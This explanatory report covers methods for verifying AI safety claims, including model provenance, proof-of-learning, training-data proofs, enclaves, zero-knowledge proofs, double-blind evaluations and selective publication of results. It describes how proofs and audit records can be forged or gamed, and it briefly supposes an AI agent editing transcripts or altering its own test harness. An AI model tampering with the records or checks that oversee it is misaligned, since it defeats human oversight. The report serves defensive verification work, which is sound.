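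The person who quantises a model can sign the new file, but that signature doesn't show that the file was faithfully produced from the developer's weights, since a sabotaged file can be signed too. A refusal rate that the developer measured on the original weights therefore has no verified link to the file that users run. Repeating the quantisation and getting an identical file would supply that link. This check would not catch original weights designed to become harmful only after quantisation, because the rebuilt file would match the harmful one.

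### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components. Software companies use it to find out which products contain a faulty component. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. SPDX can link a model to datasets with the relations "trainedOn" and "testedOn", and CycloneDX can include much of a model card's content in machine-readable form. If researchers found hazardous documents in a popular dataset, a company with good bills of materials could quickly list every model it had trained on that dataset.

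An attestation records how a step happened, while a bill of materials mainly lists what went in, and the company that writes it can leave things out. The SPDX format for these lists has a field for a safety risk rating, from "low" to "serious", which a company can fill in without any supporting test. Sidhpurwala and colleagues proposed linking these lists to model cards and system cards, but noted in 2025 that the standards for recording where data came from were still unfinished.

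Liu and Tsai describe a draft internet standard that records the hashes of the original weights, the quantised file and the quantising tool. Quantisation often also uses a sample of text to decide which weights need the most precision. None of the specifications Liu and Tsai examined requires the record to link that sample to the quantised file.

### Atlas

Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs, combines several of these methods into a chain that runs from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. The company operating the computers installs a program that creates a signed record whenever a step changes the data or the model. A separate transparency service stores the information needed to check these records. A verifier lists the expected files, operators and steps in advance, then compares the records with that list.

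Creating signed records during the work should avoid much of the reconstruction that burdened the climate assessment. Signed records also improve on the logs of experiment trackers, which Spoczynski and colleagues describe as typically unauthenticated. A verifier can check a dataset's history without necessarily seeing the data. Atlas provides stronger evidence about what ran by using enclaves, which are hardware-protected parts of a computer.

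The design assumes that the transparency service is honest, and Spoczynski and colleagues expect both model vendors and independent parties to run such services. That assumption is reasonable when a vendor wants to check a cloud company's work, but much weaker when the public wants to check the vendor, because the vendor would be running the service everyone has to trust. Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two fairly small models, the language model BERT and a program that ranks search results. A large developer's training run would involve many more machines, teams and data sources.

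### Claims about training data

A developer may claim that it filtered hazardous data, such as instructions for making pathogens more dangerous, out of a model's training set. One attestation could cover the filtering by naming the raw collection, the filter program and the cleaned collection. Another could name the cleaned collection as the input to training. But the developer could also train on data it left out of the attestation, and the finished weights don't include a record of the data used to train them.

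Researchers have tried to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given document. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites findings that such tests cannot reliably confirm or refute this, especially for large models. Other researchers have therefore looked for evidence in the training run itself. At each step, the training program processes a batch of data and slightly adjusts the model's weights. Copies of the weights saved during training, called checkpoints, record how the model changed from its random starting point to its finished form. A false account of the training data should be inconsistent with those changes.

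### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for the owner of a stolen model to prove that it trained the model. During training, the owner saves checkpoints at regular step intervals, along with the settings, the list of data in each batch and a signature of that data. The owner then encrypts the record, signs it and gives it a public timestamp.

The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random, or that they come from a model with its own valid proof. It then picks the largest changes between checkpoints in each pass through the data, repeats those stretches of training and compares the results with the saved weights. Hardware introduces small rounding differences, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the saved weights.

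These differences add up over a long run. Jia and colleagues retrained a small image classifier from start to finish with the same data order and starting weights. The new model ended up about 96% as far from the original as a separately trained model would be. After a single step, the difference was about 0.1% of that distance. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training.

The storage and computation needed depend on how often the owner saves the weights. The classifier trained for 200 passes of 390 steps each, so saving every 12 steps would produce 6,500 checkpoints. A verifier that repeated five of these 12-step stretches in each pass would redo about 15% of the training. With fewer checkpoints, the owner would need less storage but the verifier would have to repeat longer stretches.

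Jia and colleagues argued that faking a proof would take a thief at least as much computation as training the model honestly. Within two years, other researchers had found ways to fake one with less. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that an attack by Zhang and colleagues, which used specially altered training data, worked only when checkpoints were far apart. A verifier could therefore defeat it by demanding more frequent checkpoints. They then built two attacks that needed less computation and were more reliable.

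One attack exploits the verifier's tolerance for rounding. Without doing any training, the thief draws a straight line from a random starting point to the stolen weights, places fake checkpoints very close together along it, and reports an extremely small learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each step). Suppose the verifier accepts differences of up to 0.008 and each fake step moves the weights by 0.001. When the verifier repeats a step, the weights hardly move, so its result differs from the fake checkpoint by about 0.001 and the checkpoint passes. The attack succeeded even against a verifier that checked every step.

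The other attack exploits the rule of checking only the largest changes. If the verifier checks five steps per pass, the thief performs five genuine training steps that make large changes and fakes the rest with smaller changes, so the verifier checks only the genuine steps.

Fang and colleagues found that a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the step stops all these known attacks. They could not prove that it would stop future attacks, and concluded that a proof would require solving open problems in the theory of how models learn. They recommend that the trainer commit to its data in advance by publishing hashes and timestamps, so that nobody can invent suitable data later.

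### Proof-of-training-data

A model thief gains nothing from a fake proof that takes more computing power than honest training, but a developer that wants to hide part of its data might still make one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) aims to catch dishonest developers even if they have as much computing power as is realistic. The developer gives the verifier its data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier runs several tests for signs that the account is false.

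The hashes of all the training documents help determine the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes the whole order, so a developer can't finish a run and then search for a more innocuous dataset that would produce the same checkpoints.

The next test relies on the fact that models predict text unusually well just after training on it, an effect that then fades. The verifier samples documents that the developer claims to have used between two checkpoints, and measures whether the model's predictions for them improved over that interval. Fake checkpoints made by interpolating between two sets of weights fail this test because no training took place between them. The verifier also looks for unusually large jumps in the weights and repeats the training for any suspicious segments.

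Choi and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests took about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining.

The method is weakest at detecting extra data, which is the main concern with a claim about filtering. The verifier can't test whether the model remembers documents that the verifier has never seen. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code equal to 5% of the data in one of the 18 stretches of GPT-2's training. The memory test didn't detect it, although the weights made a suspicious jump and retraining exposed the difference. They concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would escape detection. If the extra data were in one stretch and produced no visible jump,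 a verifier that could retrain only one of the 18, chosen at random, would have a 1 in 18 chance of picking the right one.

Hazardous data could easily be that small a share. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 100 million tokens about dangerous biology would make up 0.001%. Choi and colleagues also warn that their method can't yet detect hidden backdoors.

The method also requires the training data to be known in advance, so it does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts during training. Leading developers now rely heavily on this kind of training. The verifier also needs confidential access to the data, weights and code, and hardware that can repeat parts of the run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proving that a model did not train on particular data as a question for future research.

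### Mathematical proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could give a much stronger guarantee because it shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. *zkDL* (2023) introduced such proofs for training neural networks. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), newer systems can combine the proofs for individual steps into one certificate for a whole run.

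Speed is the main obstacle. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a zkDL time of less than a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one second would become about 28 hours per step for a model with a trillion parameters, and training takes many thousands of steps. For logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time.

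Proving something narrower can take less computation. For example, a developer can prove that a particular checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses, and the computation this takes doesn't depend on the length of training. However, this proof reveals little about the training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a design called ZkAudit that is better suited to a claim about data filtering. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can later request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as the number of documents that a hazard detector flags.

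*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes proofs that fine-tuning followed a declared data policy. Such a proof would not cover hazardous material from the model's earlier training. Companies may also object to what these proofs reveal. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proofs hide the data but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

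Researchers have mostly worked on proving that a particular model produced a particular output. In *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) found much less work on training and data preparation, the stages that matter most for a claim about data filtering.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's method, published in September 2026, combines signed records with occasional repeats of training steps. At every step, the system records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so nobody can later remove a step without breaking the chain. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change in the weights.

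The trainer does most of the computation, and a verifier can check the certificate on a single ordinary processor core. For a 2.02-billion-parameter model, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In tests, it almost always detected added, removed and substituted data when the amount was large enough for a meaningful attack. Choi and colleagues' method did not reliably detect the additions.

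Changes to fewer steps are harder to catch. If each altered step independently had a 1% chance of being repeated, the system would catch a developer who altered 500 steps about 99% of the time, but one who altered a single step only 1% of the time. A single step can process millions of tokens at the scale of a leading model.

The certificate also lets a verifier check whether training used a specific piece of text. An auditor with a list of hazardous documents could search for each one. But the search matches hashes of exact text, so it would miss a paraphrase or translation.

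The practical version also depends on a small program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the records. Its code is scrambled, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, change or imitate it. This is a strong assumption, because the trainer controls the computer and has a lot to gain from tampering. The scrambling technique, white-box cryptography, has a poor record. In 2004, cryptographers broke the first published design for hiding a standard encryption key this way. Liu and Sharma's mathematical guarantees instead assume a cryptographically secure signer, which would be slower.

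Liu and Sharma describe their system as the first of its kind that is practical to run on language models with billions of parameters, and say it is ready for academic and open-weight models. Their largest test used two graphics chips. Leading developers train much larger models on many thousands of chips, and no one has published a trial of any of these methods at that scale.

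## Can outsiders confirm a result without seeing the model or the test?

Readers of a signed record have to trust whoever signed it, which for a private model is usually the developer. An outside laboratory could run the test itself, but then either the laboratory or the developer has to take a risk. If the laboratory sends its prompts to the developer's service, the developer can read them, and they may end up in a later model's training data. If the developer hands over the model's weights, it risks losing control of them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights so that a test could stay secret.

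Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can, in principle, let outsiders confirm a result while the model and the test both stay private. Escrow is a slower alternative, in which the developer deposits the model with a third party and the public checks the result later.

### How an enclave proves what it ran

An enclave hides the data inside it even from the computer's owner. Its security depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. A cloud company employee who inspected the memory would see only scrambled data.

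To prove what ran, the machine measures its software, which here means hashing it. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control, beginning with the firmware and ending with the test program. The weights and prompts arrive later, so the test program hashes them separately. The chip then signs a report of all these hashes. For the invented refusal test, a simplified report might look like this:

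```
firmware            sha256 77ab...
operating system    sha256 c093...
test program        sha256 1e5d...
model weights       sha256 41d9...
prompts             sha256 8c1f...
result              4,930 of 5,000 refused
verifier's number   5f21...
signature           made with the chip's private key
```

A hash of the test program is not much use unless someone knows what the program does. Reproducible builds solve this problem by letting anyone build the published source code into an identical file, which has the same hash. A verifier can rebuild the program or rely on someone else who has. If the operator secretly substituted another program, one honest person who rebuilt the published code could expose the mismatch.

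The verifier then checks that the report's signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate and that each software hash matches the expected value. It also checks that the report includes a random number the verifier has just chosen, which rules out an old report. The report also contains a temporary public key from the enclave, so the verifier can encrypt its data for that enclave alone. The verifier sends the data only if every check succeeds.

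Outsiders must still take some things on trust. The chip's lowest layers of software are closed, so only the manufacturer can rebuild them. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves. The software inside the enclave must be safe too. If it allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed the report.

A test of a private model involves two parties with secrets. Trask and colleagues compare them to two millionaires who want to know which is richer without disclosing their bank balances. Both inspect a small program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and enter their balances. AI companies have a harder problem because the code that runs the model may also be secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side redact parts of its code, while the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only approved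 functions that cannot send data out, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that tracks a model from the audit to its users. In the optional first step, the developer loads the model into an enclave, which makes a quantised version and signs the hashes of both. The signed hashes link the quantised weights to the originals, a link missing from the public files Liu and Tsai examined.

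During the audit, the developer sends the encrypted model to a new enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements. It then signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, code and data to one overall result, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.

In the last step, when someone uses the model, a third enclave loads the weights, checks that their hash matches the audited one and stops if it doesn't. Each user receives a signed statement that links the prompt, the reply, the model and the audit result.

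The prototype ran a quantised 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclaves had no GPUs, so the model ran on CPUs.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, quantised model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave, quantised model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
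| Graphics chip, unquantised model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip. But 21.7 matches the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. If the replies in the refusal test came to 1.5 million tokens, the enclave would take more than nine days and cost $87, while the graphics chip would take about two hours and cost $1.80.

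Most of this overhead came from the lack of a graphics chip, which newer enclaves can include. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports measurements by Pour Demain, a Brussels policy think tank, on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. On eight graphics chips, the protection slowed the model by about 7% in ordinary use and by 33% when auditors attached a tool that copies out the model's internal activity. The tool makes the main processor send the graphics chips many more separate instructions, and the encrypted connection between them adds a delay to each. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave service Pour Demain used.

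Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the quantised version and deploy the full one, using the signed hashes as evidence that the audit is a valid approximation. But the hashes prove only that one file came from the other. The two versions' MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, although a difference in context size may account for some of the gap. A safety score for the quantised model may likewise be wrong for the full one.

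### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). The evaluation kept the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite hidden from the evaluators and their prompts hidden from Google. Trask and colleagues describe the method in the accompanying technical report.

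Two organisations ran tests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark developed by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and came from a reserve set that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

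The AVERI test ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, both with enclave features. Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator gathers its prompts and test code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
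3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or test to develop against.
5. Each party uploads its real model or prompts, along with its code, which may have redactions.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever parties they chose in advance.

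An earlier trial in 2024 used the same approach without any secret material. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-2, an old public model, on a five-row sample of public data.

Trask and colleagues give the computing overhead as less than 5%, but they cite a 2023 NVIDIA blog post and report no measurement from the pilot. The figure is plausible, since Pour Demain measured about 7% on a much larger model. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

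The pilot fell short of the design. Google could not run Gemini using only open-source components without a major engineering effort, so neither inspection nor the list of approved functions covered all of its code. AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes for the enclave's operating system, but each build requires private signing keys, so outsiders, including AVERI, could not rebuild the system to confirm that the hashes matched the source code.

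The parties also relied on Google to sign and verify the attestation report. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude against the user. In this test, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its service also confirmed what the cloud was running. An evaluator who suspected Google of reading the prompts would have to trust Google's service to check whether it could.

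These weaknesses matter less for accidental leaks, which were a main concern of the project. Trask and colleagues cite evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models other researchers examined. The enclave probably made it much harder for prompts to enter Google's training data by mistake.

The public has very little to verify. The paper, Google DeepMind's announcement and OpenMined's account give no score for either test. They also omit the number of prompts, the hashes of the weights and prompts, and the attestation report. The evaluators may know how safely the model responded, but readers learn only that the tests took place, and only from organisations that took part. The pilot was mainly meant to show that the procedure works, so the missing scores do not suggest a bad result. But the pilot adds no safety claim about Gemini that readers can trace to evidence.

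Publishing the score, the hashes and the signed report would not have exposed any prompts. MLCommons could release the prompts when it retired them, and anyone could then check them against the hash. Readers would still need details of the grading, because AVERI's staff evaluated the model's outputs themselves and a signed report on the enclave's software would not cover their judgements.

### Proving that an output came from the attested operation

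An ordinary attestation report describes the software at the moment it started. An attacker who later exploits a bug in the program could replace the weights or overwrite the result without changing the hashes in the report. If a provider keeps several models in one enclave, an attacker could also redirect a request from a large model to a smaller one.

In November 2026, Chantasantitam and colleagues published EVOLVE, a system for proving that only the requested operation produced an output, a property called output lineage. Before deployment, a tool rewrites the program so that most memory writes, and all jumps to addresses computed while the program runs, go through a small monitor. The monitor reserves an area of memory for the output and allows only the requested model's code to write there.

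The monitor keeps four flags. One records that the operation started and another that it finished. The third changes from 1 to 0 if any code attempts a forbidden write, and the fourth does the same for a forbidden jump. The signed report covers the input, the output and the flags. The verifier accepts it only if all four flags are 1. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a proof-checking language to verify the functions that make these decisions.

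This could close a gap in the double-blind design. Trask and colleagues speculate that if an advanced model tried to alter its own harness or weights during a test, the hash would no longer match and the run would stop at once. A hash taken only at the start would not detect a later change, so the enclave would need some kind of continuous monitoring.

EVOLVE is far from ready for that job. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested it on decision trees and small neural networks that classify standard datasets. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average for the trees and 2.13 times as long for the networks. EVOLVE monitors code on the main processor, but large language models usually run on graphics chips. EVOLVE also doesn't cover physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing.

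### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A zero-knowledge proof can confirm a result without special hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to whole evaluations. The developer publishes a hash of its secret weights and translates the model's calculations into a large set of equations. For each test question, the developer produces a proof that the model with those weights gives the stated output. Anyone can check the proof in seconds without the weights.

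The developer can publish the proofs and all the outputs so that readers can calculate the score themselves. If the developer wants to hide the outputs, it can produce a further proof that they add up to the claimed score. This further proof is fairly simple for multiple-choice questions, where the program only has to compare two answers. It is much harder for the refusal test if the grader is a second AI model, because the developer would have to prove the grader's calculations too.

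The prompts could also stay private, but South and colleagues warn that readers learn nothing from a score on an unknown test alone. A hash of the prompts would at least let readers compare two models on the same hidden test, and an auditor could vouch for what the test contains.

The main obstacle in 2024 was the time needed to create the proofs.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output |
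|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds |
| Small recurrent network | 29,000 | 35 seconds |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds |
| nanoGPT, a language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds |

nanoGPT took about 20 times as long as the image generator despite having fewer parameters, partly because it performs more calculations for each output. An output from a language model is a single token, so the 1.5 million tokens in the refusal test would take about 132 years on one machine. Many machines could share the work, but nanoGPT is tiny compared with commercial models.

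Proofs are now much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds using one graphics chip. The model is more than 100,000 times as large as nanoGPT, but each token took less than a hundred-thousandth of the time to prove. At that rate, proving the refusal test's 1.5 million tokens would take about nine and a half hours and cost about $23. The proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

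However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, for which an outsider can already repeat the test.

Anthropic's FlashProve, announced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), hides the weights. According to Solberg, it proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. One graphics chip processed about 111 tokens per second, in passages of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof checks only one token, the most probable one to follow the passage, so FlashProve does not prove 111 tokens of a reply every second. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Neither mode checks whether the software made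 its random choices correctly.

Both systems also prove results for a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Rounding in commercial software can vary from run to run, but a proof needs an exact calculation, so the developer converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg found that the converted model and the original agreed on the most probable next token in 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the two versions' scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests differed by less than two percentage points. Refusals might be similarly stable, but confirming that would require testing the converted model. A company could avoid the problem by serving the converted version to its customers.

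### Is the tested model the one that users get?

A valid proof or attestation of a test shows that a model with certain weights achieved the score, but users may still receive replies from another model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, quantising the weights or reducing the amount of reasoning. Anthropic points out that a company that routes requests between models could also make the switch, or an attacker could alter the replies.

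The last step of Attestable Audits addresses this by running the served model in an enclave too. South and colleagues suggest that users who have received a reply could challenge the provider to give a zero-knowledge proof that weights with the published hash produced it. If a provider secretly used another model for 5% of its replies, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This works only if the provider can't predict which replies users will challenge.

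Another method takes a fingerprint of the numbers inside the model as it runs. *TOPLOC* reports that this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, without a false alarm. But Song notes that the verifier needs the weights, the full text the model received and the random seed, which customers of a private model don't have.

Song's own system tries to prove what ordinary commercial software computed. The provider commits in advance to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and method of choosing tokens. After each reply, it proves a random selection of the calculations, allowing for normal rounding. At the default setting, a provider could skip or corrupt just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song's full proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450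 seconds.

A safety claim depends on more than the model's weights. Standing instructions greatly changed Fable 5.1's failure rate on harmful requests, for example, and a hash of the weights would not detect a change to those instructions. Song's commitment would cover the hidden instructions, but its first version leaves out separate models that filter requests or replies. A provider could weaken such a filter after the test without invalidating any proof about the main model.

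### Tang's proposal for checking system cards

In August 2026, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, set out a plan covering every step from test to product in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* Tang contrasts AI models with operating systems that have reproducible builds, where people with the same list of component hashes know they have the same software. The name "Model 4.5" offers no such assurance, because the model behind it may change from one day to the next.

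Tang proposes that developers first publish a hash of every deployed snapshot as part of the model's name. The model in the refusal test, for example, might be called "model-a-41d9" instead of "model-a". Developers would also use deterministic inference, so that others could repeat a run exactly. They would then run the system card's tests inside an enclave, which would keep the full transcripts, hashes of the inputs and a signed attestation in a record that nobody could alter.

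The last step is escrow, in which the developer deposits an exact copy of the deployed system and commits to a schedule for releasing it. Tang suggests that the release could happen once public models surpass the system on every risk the developer tracks, so that it would add little danger. Anyone could then check the hash and repeat the tests. Before the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the hidden model produced particular outputs.

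The hash adds little on its own, because users cannot hash weights they never see. It is useful because it commits the developer to specific weights before anyone knows which results people will question. A user who saved a suspicious reply in 2026 could run the same prompt on the revealed model years later and compare the two replies character by character. The comparison would also require the hidden instructions, the random seed, and the original software and type of chip, so the deposit would have to include much more than the weights.

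Escrow also keeps old results repeatable after a developer deletes a retired model. Tang leaves open who would hold the copy. A government institute, a court-appointed custodian or several organisations that each held part of a decryption key could do it, but the developer would have to trust them not to leak it. The release condition might also never be met for models with unusual abilities in biology or hacking, which the public has most reason to want checked.

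### Choosing between enclaves, proofs and escrow

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates enclaves as low in overhead but limited in what outsiders can verify, and proofs as higher in overhead but strong in verifiability. The drawback of escrow is that the developer eventually gives up the secrecy of its model.

| | Enclave | Cryptographic proof | Escrow |
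|---|---|---|---|
| What people must trust | The chip manufacturer and the software inside | The mathematics and the proof-checking software | The custodian, and the developer's promise to allow release |
| Main cost | About 7% more computing time for ordinary use, plus legal and code review | Roughly 40 to 90 times the ordinary computing time | Secure storage, later reruns and the eventual loss of secrecy |
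| When the public can check | Once the parties publish the signed report | Once the developer publishes the proof | After release, perhaps years later |
| What it leaves unproved | Changes after start-up, unless something monitors them | How the ordinary commercial version behaves | Everything, until release |

The range for proofs combines Solberg's measurements with Song's figure of 71 to 93 times for FlashProve.

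For a short test with fixed prompts, a proof is now affordable, and readers don't have to trust a chip manufacturer. Long tests of AI agents are much slower and more expensive to prove. One run of the hacking exercise described earlier could use 100 million tokens. At Sable's rate, proving it would take about 26 days on one graphics chip and cost about $1,600, even for a 32-billion-parameter model. An enclave could record the same run with little delay, but the simulated computers that the agent attacks would also have to run inside an enclave. Otherwise, the report would not show whether they behaved as described.

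## How can a chain be falsified or made to mislead?

Someone can falsify a record, for instance by editing a transcript, but hashes and signatures make much of this detectable. Someone can also give a false overall picture by selecting which authentic records to publish. Enclaves and proofs protect individual runs, but the developer usually still decides which runs to make and which to publish.

### Threats at each link

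| Link | What could go wrong | Who could do it | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the card | The wording is stronger than the table behind it | Whoever writes or edits the card | A reader who compares the two |
| Analysis script | It drops unfavourable runs | The evaluation team | A full list of runs, with a reason for each exclusion |
| Transcripts | Someone edits or deletes them | Anyone who can write to the log, including an AI agent | A hash in a transparency log from the time of the run |
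| Grader | It counts harmful answers as refusals | The evaluation team, or the grader's supplier through an update | Outsiders who regrade a random sample |
| Prompt set | Easier prompts replace harder ones | The evaluation team | A hash published before the test |
| Model snapshot | The tested model is not the one on sale | The developer, or a company that hosts the model | The same hash in the test record and in an attestation from the live service |
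| Training record | It omits data or describes training that never happened | The training team | Data hashes published before training, plus repeats of some steps |
| Choice of runs to publish | Unpublished runs gave worse results | The developer | Registration before each run, with prompts that an outsider controls |

Several of these defences depend on timing. If a developer publishes the hash of its prompts after the test, the hash will match whatever prompts it used. If an engineer edits a transcript before anyone hashes it, every later hash in the chain will still match. Hashes can't expose an invented transcript, but an enclave, a proof or an outside rerun probably would.

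A lenient grader is easier to catch, as long as outsiders can see the transcripts. In the invented refusal test, the grader recorded 4,930 refusals. If 70 of those were actually harmful answers, an outsider who regraded 200 of the recorded refusals at random would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one. This check works whether the leniency was deliberate or accidental.

### The best of 27

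Selection is harder to detect because nobody has to alter anything. Suppose a developer trains 27 variants of a model that are all equally safe, and tests each on 500 harmful requests. Every variant has a 90% chance of refusing any given request. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a score, is:

```
√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points
```

The highest of 27 independent scores is, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above the true value. With a true value of 90% and a standard error of 1.34 points, the best variant should therefore score about 90 + 2.0 × 1.34, or 92.7%.

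If the developer publishes only that score, the model seems to fail on 7.3% of requests instead of 10%, a 27% reduction, although no variant is safer than the others. The developer could sign the transcripts, log their hashes and run the test in an enclave, and every check would pass. But new tests of the winning variant, with new prompts, would average a 10% failure rate.

The gain grows slowly with the number of attempts. The best of 10 variants would score about 92.1%, and the best of 100 about 93.4%. Lengthening the test reduces the gain more than limiting the attempts does. With 5,000 requests, the best of 27 would exceed the true score by only about 0.8 points. The gain would also be smaller if the variants answered the same prompts and tended to fail on the same ones, because their scores would vary less.

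Some selection is legitimate, since developers should release their best model. If the variants' true scores also varied by about 1.3 points, the top-scoring variant would score about 93.8%, and its true score would average about 91.9%. Half of the apparent gain would be real, but readers could not tell this from the published score.

On a test of dangerous abilities, a lower score makes a model look safer. If a model's true success rate on hacking tasks is 10%, its lowest score across 27 such tests would be about 7.3%.

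### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site estimates a rating for each model from these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that some developers had tested many private variants and could publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and Google had 10 in the first three months of that year. Meta's total was 43 when a separate leaderboard for models that handle images was included.

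Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they ran their own test. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 17-point gap means the higher-rated model would win only about 52% of contests, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

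LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so chance can explain the gap. But a developer that publishes the best of many scores benefits from this kind of chance variation.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes came in. If the margins of error in the identical-copy experiment are standard 95% margins, the best of 27 equally good variants would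 gain about 20 points by chance, which is between the two sides' estimates.

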